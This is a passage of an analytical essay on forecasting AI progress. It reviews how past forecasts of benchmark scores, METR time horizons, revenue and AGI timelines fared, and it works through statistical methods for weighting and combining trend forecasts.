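Costa's comparison of MMLU with its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, shows how much the choice of scale can matter. For the same six systems, the slope was 0.976 on a log-odds scale, 1.312 in plain percentages and 1.984 on a logarithmic scale. Depending on the scale, an analyst could report that the new test leaves the gaps between models about the same, widens them by a third or doubles them.

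Kinniment and colleagues changed METR's task collection again in November 2026, which makes forecasts based on version 1.1, such as Cotra's, harder to score. Costa recommends choosing systems that cover the full range of earlier scores and testing them on both the old and new versions of a benchmark.

### Which claims about pace survive?

| Claim | Does it survive a change of scale? |
|---|---|
| One model does better than another on METR's tasks. | Yes, if the change preserves order and the gap is larger than the measurement error. |
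| The best time horizon will pass a stated length by a stated date. | Yes, but a new set of tasks could change the result. |
| Time horizons double every few months. | Partly. The rate survives an error that affects all human times equally, but new tasks or a new definition can change it. |
| Time horizons have grown faster since 2024. | Probably, on a logarithmic scale, though the size of the increase is uncertain. |
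| AI capability is growing exponentially. | No. The same data give a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and nobody knows which scale has equal steps in capability. |

Exponential growth still describes time horizons well. As a claim about capability in general, it is a *measurement artefact*, because it disappears on another reasonable scale. The claim that general capability accelerated in 2024 is *not fairly tested*. A useful check, which Lewis has not tried, would be to calculate the ECI separately from older and newer benchmarks and see whether both show the acceleration.

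## How accurate were forecasts that relied on these rules?

A forecast that gives a score and a date avoids much of the argument about scales, because anyone can check it later. Forecasters have published many of these since 2016, and some have since graded them.

### The 2021 contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Steinhardt's research group started a contest to predict the best score on each of four benchmarks every June for the next four years. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per question. Two of the benchmarks were MATH and MMLU. The third tested whether a system could recognise actions in videos, and the fourth whether it could classify pictures slightly altered to fool it.

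In *AI forecasting one year in* (2022), Steinhardt compared the first forecasts with the results. The forecasters had expected scores of 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The actual scores were 50.3% and about 68%, both in the far tails of their ranges. Video recognition improved somewhat faster than expected, but resistance to altered pictures improved more slowly than expected.

The MATH record stood at 6.9% when the contest began, and the forecasters expected the odds of solving a problem to roughly double by June 2022. Researchers had tested few models on MATH, so the forecasters had hardly any trend to extend. The odds rose almost 14-fold because Google published Minerva, a model with extra training on mathematical text, on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had published it a day later, the record would still have been about 7%, and the same forecast would have been too high.

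Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could give, but this doesn't fully explain the error. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. Minerva's 2022 score was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. The contest's forecast for June 2025 was a score of just over 50%, which Steinhardt had found surprisingly high. OpenAI's o1 passed 90% on a sample of the problems nine months before that date.

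Steinhardt also made forecasts for the second year, using past trends and a list of specific improvements that seemed likely. By June 2023, the records were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. According to *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), these results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's ranges, so both forecasts were good. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasters were again far off on MMLU. Their median forecast was 72.5%, although Steinhardt estimated that combining two models that existed at the time would already have scored 74.2%.

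Whether a good forecast turns out to be accurate can depend on the contest's detailed rules. The paper that reported the 2023 record on MATH also described a method that scored about 10 points higher, but that method used training data the rules did not allow.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were subject-matter experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on questions of all kinds. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities each group gave to AI developments that later happened.

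| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Some of them had missed recent news. In the first round, their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was only 55%, barely above what Minerva had just reached. Better language models would raise all four outcomes, so the outcomes are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

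The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

Across all 38 tournament questions that had resolved, individual forecasters did not beat either a rule that predicted no change or a rule that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but there was still no evidence that the median beat the trend rule.

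That result is weaker evidence about AI than it seems, because many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions. A no-change forecast would, however, have been very inaccurate on the MATH benchmark.

Metaculus has a mixed record on AI. An analysis of 64 resolved AI questions in 2021, cited in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a comparison of Metaculus forecasts with a simple formula based on how often similar events had happened before. The forecasts beat the formula by 1.25 points across all 1,373 questions, but by only 0.88 on the 56 about AI. AI may be harder to predict, or Metaculus may have asked harder questions about it.

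### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a newsletter and website, asked its readers to predict AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results for 421 respondents. Revenue figures are annualised, meaning one month's revenue multiplied by 12.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
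| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, or 72% after o3 | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, or 24% after o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

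The benchmark forecasts were much better than those of 2021. However, some were easier to make than they look in the table, because OpenAI announced its o3 model during the survey. Anyone who answered after that knew that the FrontierMath record had jumped from 2% to 24%.

Respondents' explanations show which rules they used. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores climb quickly to saturation once they reach the steep part of an S-curve, so they forecast scores near 90%, which was too high. On Cybench, some respondents ignored the existing trend because the tasks looked hard, and others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test. Both groups' forecasts were too low.

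The revenue forecasts had the largest error. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Even tripling the correct starting figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

Cotra came third in the survey, with errors in both directions. Cotra registered the forecasts about a week before OpenAI announced o3. In a review on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports that they were too high on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, and that the revenue forecast was about $17 billion.

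### How closely has AI followed *AI 2027*?

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might automate its own research and then far surpass humans. It assumes that growth will be faster than a constant-rate trend because AI systems will speed up AI research. Its authors have graded it twice by dividing the actual pace of progress by the predicted pace.

The first grading, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure comes from averaging within each category, such as revenue or compute, before averaging across categories. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, because seven of them concerned compute, which was mostly on schedule.

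The results for particular measures varied widely:

- **Software problems.** The scenario had the best SWE-bench Verified score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain.
- **Revenue.** OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- **Company value.** OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025. The leading company in the scenario had reached that value in June.
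- **Time horizons.** Growth was at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' model in which a superhuman coder arrives on the scenario's schedule. It was at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they had originally published, which contained an error.

The authors also overestimated how much AI was speeding up software research, partly because their starting estimate was too high. After publication, a METR experiment found that AI tools had slowed experienced programmers down in early 2025. The authors then lowered their estimate for early 2025, so their new estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their old one for the start.

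In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall grade to 70–90% of the predicted pace. Progress may have sped up, but the update also dropped older predictions from the calculation, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had gone badly. The largest miss was now public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey used to measure it. The scenario's chapter on China, in which the government merges its AI projects and makes computing power a high priority, had not come true either.

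One target for the end of 2026 looks out of reach. A typical run of the model on the scenario's schedule has AI completing tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, with 80% reliability. METR's figure for GPT-6 Astra was about 40 hours, at only 50% reliability.

The authors moved their expected dates later during 2025, but in November 2026 the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is very rapid progress driven by AI systems that do AI research.

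### Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon

On 14 January 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. The record was 4 hours 49 minutes, held by Claude Opus 4.5. Doubling every seven months, as in METR's original trend, would bring it to about 18 hours. Cotra suspected that the recent pace was faster and chose a median of 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40.

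Seven weeks later, Cotra wrote that the forecast already felt much too conservative. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, so one more doubling would reach the forecast's median with ten months left in the year. The estimate was very uncertain, but Opus 4.6 had also solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours. Cotra's new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours.

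That guess went beyond extending the trend. Cotra argued that long tasks may not be much harder than medium ones, because people can split them up. An hour of debugging is nearly impossible to divide among several programmers, but a month-long project can be split into smaller jobs with a written plan. AI agents that could manage such plans and reliably do tasks of about 80 hours might be able to keep making progress on projects of any size. Cotra thought this probably wouldn't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.

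The table compares these forecasts with extrapolations at the pace of 2025, when horizons doubled about every 135 days. That doubling time was public before Cotra made the first forecast.

| Method | Longest horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| From Opus 4.5, at the long-run pace | 18 hours |
| Cotra's median in January | 24 hours |
| From Opus 4.5, at the 2025 pace | 38 hours |
| From Opus 4.6, at the 2025 pace | 65 hours |
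| Cotra's guess in March | Over 100 hours |

METR's figure of 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra is well above the January median and at the top of the original range, so Cotra was right to raise the forecast in March. But as of early December, the new guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5, and therefore further off than the January median. OpenAI released Astra in September, and extrapolating from Opus 4.6 at the 2025 pace gives about 37 hours for that month, close to METR's figure.

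The match may be partly luck, because METR changed its tasks in November and a longer horizon could appear before the year ends. Still, it suggests that the January forecast gave too much weight to the slower long-run trend and that the March forecast added more acceleration than the data supported.

Results so far have been closer to Cotra's other forecasts for 2026. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the best ECI score at the end of the year was 169, up from 154, almost exactly in line with the existing trend of 15.5 points a year. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* used 161 as the current score in August, slightly below the 163 expected from a straight line between Cotra's two figures.

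Cotra had also listed five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by December, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviewed them in August:

- Of the easier tasks, AI had finished a Pokémon game and solved the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, and it could probably write a simple visual novel. It had not yet made a coherent four-minute film. Whether it could organise a child's birthday party was unclear.
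- Of the harder tasks, AI had arguably done one, research worthy of a top mathematics journal, though perhaps not the writing of the paper. It was nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests.

Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than predicted. However, the original probabilities implied that AI would complete about four easier tasks and one harder one by December, so completing three easier tasks and one harder one by mid-August is only a little ahead of schedule. Cotra also notes that the tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

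In January, Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to take over nearly all AI research by the end of 2026. In the March post, Cotra found no solid trend that ruled this out. The AI Digest's survey for 2026 is still open, so most forecasts for the year have no final score yet.

### What AI researchers expected in 2016 and 2022

For longer forecasts, the best-known source is a survey of researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Katja Grace of AI Impacts ran it in 2016 with 352 respondents and repeated it in 2022 with about 740. She asked both groups when AI would reach the same 32 milestones.

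| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2019 | 2027 | 2019 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2026 | 2025 | 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
| Beat the best humans at Angry Birds | 2020 | 2024 | Not by 2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Not by 2023 |
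| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | By 2026 |

When Alexander checked the surveys in 2023, the first looked remarkably good, with six milestones reached earlier than expected and six later. The second looked terrible, with nine milestones early and none late. Respondents had given eight of those nine less than a 10% chance of happening so early. At least three of the nine, including the poker victory, had already happened when researchers answered the survey.

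The earliest median in the 2022 survey was 2024, so no milestone could have been late by 2023. This makes the count of nine early and none late weaker evidence against the forecasts than it seems. The eight extreme misses are better evidence, because we would expect about three if each of the 32 milestones had a 10% chance of arriving that soon.

Alexander suspects that respondents chose a number of years that sounded reasonable instead of extending a trend. Someone who always answers "about six years" would be right in 2016 about something that happens in 2022, but would still say "about six years" if asked again in 2022. Between those years, a forecaster with no new information should have kept the predicted year the same, while one who always gives the same number of years would have moved it six years later. The predicted year for the median milestone moved three years later, halfway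 between the two, so the good results of 2016 may have been partly luck.

Answers also depended heavily on wording. In the 2016 survey, the median forecast for when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061, but it was 2138 when the question was about every occupation instead.

Sarma and colleagues report that researchers' median date for the first question moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between the 2022 survey and the one a year later. If forecasters already take account of everything they know, their next revision should be as likely to move the date later as earlier. Such a large shift in one year suggests that the earlier forecasts underrated AI, though it doesn't show that the new ones are right.

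The Forecasting Research Institute now runs LEAP, a three-year panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that the panel's experts and superforecasters raised their expectations of AI's impact between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026. Those forecasts are for 2040, so nobody can score them for a long time.

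### The wrong input in the biological-anchors model

In 2020 Cotra published a model that predicted when AGI would arrive based on a compute milestone. Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train such a system using comparisons with biology, including the computing capacity of the human brain and all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. The model then projected when developers would have that much "effective compute", meaning compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The central estimate was in the 2050s.

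Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) attributes the model's error mainly to a far too low estimate of algorithmic progress. The model's estimates of spending and chip prices were fairly accurate. But its estimate of how much better algorithms would improve training efficiency was about 30% a year, whereas Epoch AI later estimated about 200%. Together with smaller errors in other inputs, this led to a projection that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year instead of 10.7-fold.

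Suppose AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute of GPT-3. Developers would reach that level in about 22 years if effective compute grew 3.6-fold a year from 2020, and in about 12 years if it grew 10.7-fold a year.

Cotra had said that algorithms were the least researched part of the model. The main evidence was one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 70% a year. Cotra assumed slower progress for AGI because researchers could not work on it as directly. Extending the measured trend would have been more accurate, but would still have greatly underestimated progress. Later research found that algorithmic progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the improvements.

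A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests another explanation, that social pressure shaped the conclusion and Cotra would have adjusted some other input to keep the date respectable. The reviewer replies that only one suitable study of algorithms existed, which left little room for adjustment. The commenter answers that Cotra later shortened the forecast through about five changes, none of which was simply to assume faster algorithmic progress, so there were other ways to reach an earlier date. Outsiders would find it hard to test whether social pressure influenced the forecast.

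When the analyst John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into an updated version of the model, the predicted date moved to 2030. This fits many current forecasts, but that agreement doesn't show the date is right. So far, we can score only the model's inputs. The model also understated the uncertainty in its forecast. It put the chance of AGI arriving as early as many people now expect at under 10%, which one critic blamed on the use of single values for inputs that should have been ranges.

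### Do forecasters underestimate benchmarks and overestimate real-world effects?

Most forecasts made in 2021 and 2022 underestimated how well AI would do on tests. Forecasts for 2025 were too low on Cybench and OSWorld, about right on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, and too high on SWE-bench Verified. People often sum up this record by saying that AI does better than expected on tests and worse than expected in the world, but the part about tests doesn't fit the 2025 forecasts.

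This doesn't prove that forecasters have learned, because the two groups differed. Hypermind's contestants were generalists, while half of the AI Digest's respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. A group that expects fast progress will look accurate in a year when progress is fast. But within the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected this milestone earlier were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

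The second half of the summary does not hold for revenue, which even these optimistic respondents underestimated by nearly half. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the chemical, biological and nuclear risk from its models to "high" in 2025, which it did.

Other real-world forecasts were too high, including those for public concern and for the speed-up in software research. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (2026) lists three predictions that company leaders made for 2025 and that had not come true by the following January. Elon Musk had expected chatbots to become smarter than humans, Sam Altman had expected fully autonomous AI workers, and Dario Amodei had expected AI to write 90% of all code. These leaders had a commercial interest in high expectations, so their record is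 weak evidence of how accurate forecasters are in general.

Three other patterns fit the record better. The first is that many of the worst misses came when a new method arrived soon after the forecast, as Minerva and o3 did. Forecasters can't foresee such a change from a trend line, but expecting a sudden leap is also risky. Jones predicted projects a hundred times larger, and that prediction failed.

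Wrong starting values are another common cause of error. The revenue forecast began from an outdated figure, and *AI 2027* began from an overestimate of how much AI was helping programmers. Checking the latest value is much easier than predicting the growth rate, and it would have reduced both errors.

Finally, forecasters have tended to underestimate progress on work that is easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes a forecaster who expected time horizons on easy-to-check software tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. They were about 20 times as long, while horizons on ordinary work inside AI companies were a half to a third as long as on METR's tasks. Cotra's list shows a similar split, with AI advancing much faster than predicted in mathematics but still not close to planning a wedding.

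The common summary has *failed* as a general rule, mainly because it did not hold for revenue. The claim that expert judgement improves on a trend line is *not fairly tested* for AI, because few reviews have scored both on the same AI questions.

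## How much weight should each rule get in a forecast?

A forecaster with several rules of thumb can make a forecast from each and average them, giving more weight to the rules with better records.

### From past errors to weights

The forecaster first scores each rule on results that nobody used to fit it. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022), in *Forecast combinations*, review over fifty years of research on what to do next. A standard method, which Bates and Granger proposed in 1969, makes each weight inversely proportional to the rule's mean squared error (MSE):

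w_i = (1/MSE_i) / (1/MSE_1 + … + 1/MSE_N)

N is the number of rules, and the weights add up to 1. If one rule typically misses by 10 points and another by 20, their mean squared errors are 100 and 400, so they get weights of 80% and 20%. The formula leaves out any tendency of the rules to miss in the same direction. This loses information in theory, but Wang and colleagues report that such simplified weights have done better in practice, because correlations between errors are hard to estimate.

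With few tests, the weights mostly reflect luck. Suppose two rules are equally accurate, with independent errors that follow a bell curve. After three tests of each, there is a 39% chance that the formula splits the weights more unevenly than 75 to 25, and a 10% chance that it goes beyond 90 to 10. A remedy is to shrink the weights towards equality:

final weight = s × w_i + (1 − s) × 1/N, where s = n/(n + k)

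Here n is the number of tests, and k is the number of tests needed for the record to count as much as the equal split. The forecaster has to choose k by judgement. With k = 4, two tests give s = 1/3, so two thirds of the final weight comes from the equal split.

### Why simple averages are hard to beat

Equal weights are a strong default. In the M4 competition, which covered 100,000 data series, a plain average of several methods came third on the yearly series. The three best methods overall each learned from the whole collection of series, according to Wang and colleagues, but AI forecasters have only a handful of series to learn from.

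Researchers call this the forecast combination puzzle, because well-chosen unequal weights should in theory beat equal ones. The usual explanation is that estimating the weights adds error. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) describes research showing that the estimated best weights are often further from the true best weights than equal weights are. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) adds that a plain average can win when the true best weights are close to equal, because estimating them then gains little.

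Wang and colleagues recommend simple averages when the record is short or the process being forecast has changed, and both conditions apply to AI. But including poor forecasts can make an average worse. One approach they describe first drops any method that does worse than a naive baseline, then removes near-duplicates whose errors are highly correlated.

### How errors grow with distance

A forecast also needs a range, and the best evidence on how wide to make it comes from other technologies. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six formulas on the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. It repeatedly fitted each formula to the early years of a technology's cost data and predicted the later ones. One formula fitted the past well but made such large and erratic errors on new data that the paper dropped it.

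The other five formulas performed similarly. The square root of the logarithmic error grew by about 0.025 a year. In an example using data up to 2009, the expected error in the cost of solar electricity was a factor of two for 2020 and about five for 2030. Differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between formulas, so knowing how erratic a series is can matter more than choosing the best formula.

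Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, turned this idea into a formula for the range. They model technological progress as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

y_t is the logarithm of the cost in year t, μ is the average yearly change, and n_t is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so shocks accumulate. If progress instead followed a fixed line, a bad year would have no lasting effect.

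For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, the expected squared error is

K² × (τ + τ²/m)

multiplied by (m − 1)/(m − 3), because K is itself an estimate. The τ comes from shocks that have not happened yet. The τ²/m comes from the error in the estimated growth rate, which the forecaster repeats every year. The table shows the typical error in multiples of K, leaving out the correction for estimating K.

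| Years ahead | With 5 years of data | With 15 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 4.1 |

When the forecast horizon (τ) is longer than the period the data covers (m), most of the forecast error comes from error in the estimated growth rate. A trend fitted to three years of data is therefore a poor guide to anything more than about three years ahead.

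Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, with over 6,000 forecasts. As predicted, errors grew the further ahead the forecasts looked, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the basic formula implied, because good years tended to follow good years. Allowing for this makes forecast ranges about 40% wider. Forecasts also improved as they were fitted to more years of data, up to 16, which is a reason not to discard older data too quickly.

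They also found that technologies that improve faster are more erratic. Their fastest example, DNA sequencing, had a K of 0.83 in natural logarithms, so a typical yearly shock multiplied or divided its cost by about 2.3.

A forecast's range can leave out part of the error. In late 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extended its capability trend by three years and converted the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% range of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The top of that range is about 11.5 times the bottom. Uncertainty in the growth rate alone gives a factor of 11.4 over three years, so the range leaves almost no room for random shocks or a change of trend.

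### The chance of a trend break

Trend extrapolation cannot predict breaks in a trend, as Sarma and colleagues point out, but a forecaster can include a yearly chance of one. The record for time horizons covers about seven years and has one fairly clear break, around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. If breaks occur at a constant average rate, one in seven years implies a chance of about 13% a year, with a 90% confidence interval from less than 1% to 49%.

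If the possible further acceleration since late 2025 counts as a second break, the estimated chance of a break in any given year rises to 25%, with an interval from 5% to 59%. A working value of 20% lies between the two estimates, but the data are also consistent with much lower or higher values. At 20%, the chance of at least one break in three years is 49%.

A break in the trend could make growth faster or slower. *METR Time Horizons* argued that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending and developers could no longer expand it so quickly. METR's November 2026 estimate did not yet show a slowdown.

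Forecasters can also fit a trend over several different periods and compare the results. *From Sputnik to Starship* reports a statistical test suggesting that the cost of launching cargo into space began to fall faster with experience around 2010. Its main forecast uses growth in launches since that year, and alternative forecasts use growth over the last 10 or 30 years. If the results differ widely, the forecast depends heavily on whether the latest pace will last.

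### A worked forecast: the time horizon in September 2027

The forecast starts from GPT-6 Astra's 40-hour time horizon in September 2026. METR's recent and original doubling times, 3.6 and seven months, give two forecasts for a model released twelve months later:

- 40 × 2^(12/3.6) = about 400 hours
- 40 × 2^(12/7) = about 130 hours

The table tests the two approaches on earlier models. The recent-pace column uses doubling times that forecasters published before each result, 3.5 months for the first test and 135 days for the second.

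| Test | Seven-month pace | Recent pace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1 hour) to Claude Opus 4.5, nine months later | 2.4 hours | 5.9 hours | 4.8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) to GPT-6 Astra, about seven months later | 24 hours | 37 hours | 40 hours |

Errors should be measured in doublings, since a miss by a factor of two is equally serious at any task length. In the two tests, the long-run pace was too low by 0.98 and 0.74 doublings, while the recent pace missed by 0.30 and 0.11. Weighting each rule by the inverse of its mean squared error would give the recent pace 94% of the weight. But both tests come from a period of fast growth, and METR changed its tasks during the second. Shrinking with k = 4, which moves the weights two-thirds of the way toward an equal split, reduces the recent pace's weight to 65%.

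The next step is to average the forecasts on a logarithmic scale, which means averaging the number of doublings instead of the hours. Otherwise the larger forecast would dominate. The two paces imply 3.33 and 1.71 doublings, so the combined forecast is

0.65 × 3.33 + 0.35 × 1.71 = 2.77 doublings, or about 270 hours

Other weights would give these results:

| Weight on the recent pace | Forecast |
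|---|---|
| 0% | 130 hours |
| 25% | 175 hours |
| 50% | 230 hours |
| 65% | 270 hours |
| 75% | 305 hours |
| 94% | 375 hours |
| 100% | 400 hours |

For the range, a formula in Wang and colleagues adds the disagreement between the forecasts to their own errors. The squares of independent errors add up, so in squared doublings:

- **Disagreement between the two paces:** 0.65 × 0.35 × 1.62² = 0.60.
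- **Each forecast's own error:** 0.8² = 0.64. The 0.8 is a judgement, close to the long-run pace's typical miss in the two tests. The recent pace did much better, but two good results are not enough to justify a narrow range.
- **A possible break:** 0.2 × 0.81² = 0.13. This assumes a 20% chance of a break halfway through the year that adds or removes 1.62 doublings a year, the difference between the two paces.

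The total is 1.37, and its square root is 1.17 doublings. If the errors follow a bell curve, an 80% range extends 1.28 times that far on each side, which gives about 95 to 770 hours.

That range is for METR's published figure on a similar set of tasks. A forecast of how long such tasks would really take people must also allow for errors in METR's human times. ErnestScribbler's figure for a systematic error is a factor of 2.3, or 1.2 doublings. Treating that as one standard deviation adds 1.44 (1.2 squared) to the total and widens the range to roughly 60 to 1,200 hours, or a week and a half to about seven months of work.

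Some published ranges leave out uncertainty in the sample of tasks used to measure the trend. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) extends METR's trend in the length of tasks AI can complete to estimate when it will reach a working month and a working year. The paper states that its range covers variation between models but not uncertainty in METR's sample of tasks.

Changing the assumed yearly chance of a break from 1% to 49% only moves the range for METR's figure from about 100–730 hours to 90–820. The assumed size of each forecast's own error matters more. One of Farmer and Lafond's formulas relating speed to randomness would put that error at about 1.3 doublings for a trend as fast as the recent one, which would widen the range to about 70–1,080 hours. But no technology in their data improved even half as fast, so the formula may not apply.

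### Weights by type of question

The table lists suggested weights for forecasts up to a year ahead. The weights are judgements based on how the rules have performed, and a forecaster with new test results should change them.

| Question | Main forecast | Forecast for the remaining weight | Evidence that would change the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Scaling law for the same training recipe, 90% | Other curves that fit almost as well | A pre-registered forecast for a much larger model |
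| Average score over many tasks | Recent trend, 65% | Long-run trend | Several new models in a row on the same side of the forecast |
| Score on a single task | S-curve fitted to that task, 40% | How much similar tasks improved over the same period | Steady gains in the probability of the right answer, across several training runs |
| Saturation date | Straight line through the log-odds, 50% | Lifetimes of similar benchmarks | A check of how many questions have wrong answers |
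| Real-world effect | The effect's own past growth, 75% | Growth implied by benchmark scores | Trials that measure both the benchmark score and the effect |

The 40% for single tasks comes from the study in which 18 of 46 tasks improved smoothly. For real-world effects, the main forecast should use direct data such as revenue or hours saved, since benchmarks mostly measure work that a computer can check.

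Sudden emergence and hardware overhang do not predict a particular value, so a forecaster cannot average them with a trend. It is better to treat them as a chance of an unusually high result. When current models do no better than random guessing on a specific ability, the forecaster should still allow a real possibility of success, because such scores have often been misleading. An overhang justifies at most a few percent probability of an enormous jump, in line with the record of other technologies, unless somebody has measured the spare computing power and shown that it would soon become usable.

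Between one and three years ahead, the weights should move towards equality, because a pace that has lasted two years may not last another three. In the time-horizon example, the forecasts from the two paces differ by a factor of three after one year and a factor of 29 after three years, when they are about 41,000 and 1,400 hours. A single central estimate would leave out this gap, which planners need to know about. Beyond three years, it is more useful to publish a separate forecast for each pace, with its probability.

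### Can so few series support numerical weights?

These numbers may be more precise than the evidence allows. Time horizons, the ECI and mathematics benchmarks all measure the same few models, so one surprising release can affect every series at once. Different rules can also fail together. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on cumulative production. In the vast majority of cases, both missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

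Averaging forecasts helps less when they share errors, as does averaging over benchmark tasks. For the same reason, twenty tests on closely related benchmarks may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones, so the n in the shrinkage formula should be correspondingly small.

A forecaster cannot avoid choosing weights. Using only the recent trend gives it a weight of 100%, which is a stronger claim than giving it 65%. Stating the weights lets other people change them and see how the forecast changes. For a one-year forecast, the exact weights matter little compared with the overall uncertainty. Moving the weight on the recent pace from 50% to 75% raises the forecast by about a third, while the upper end of the 80% range is eight times the lower end. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) finds more generally that uncertainty in the individual forecasts can easily swamp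 the effect of different weights.

The objection is much stronger for a three-year forecast, where the same change in weights would more than double the central estimate. The available tests are too few and too closely related to show which weights are better.
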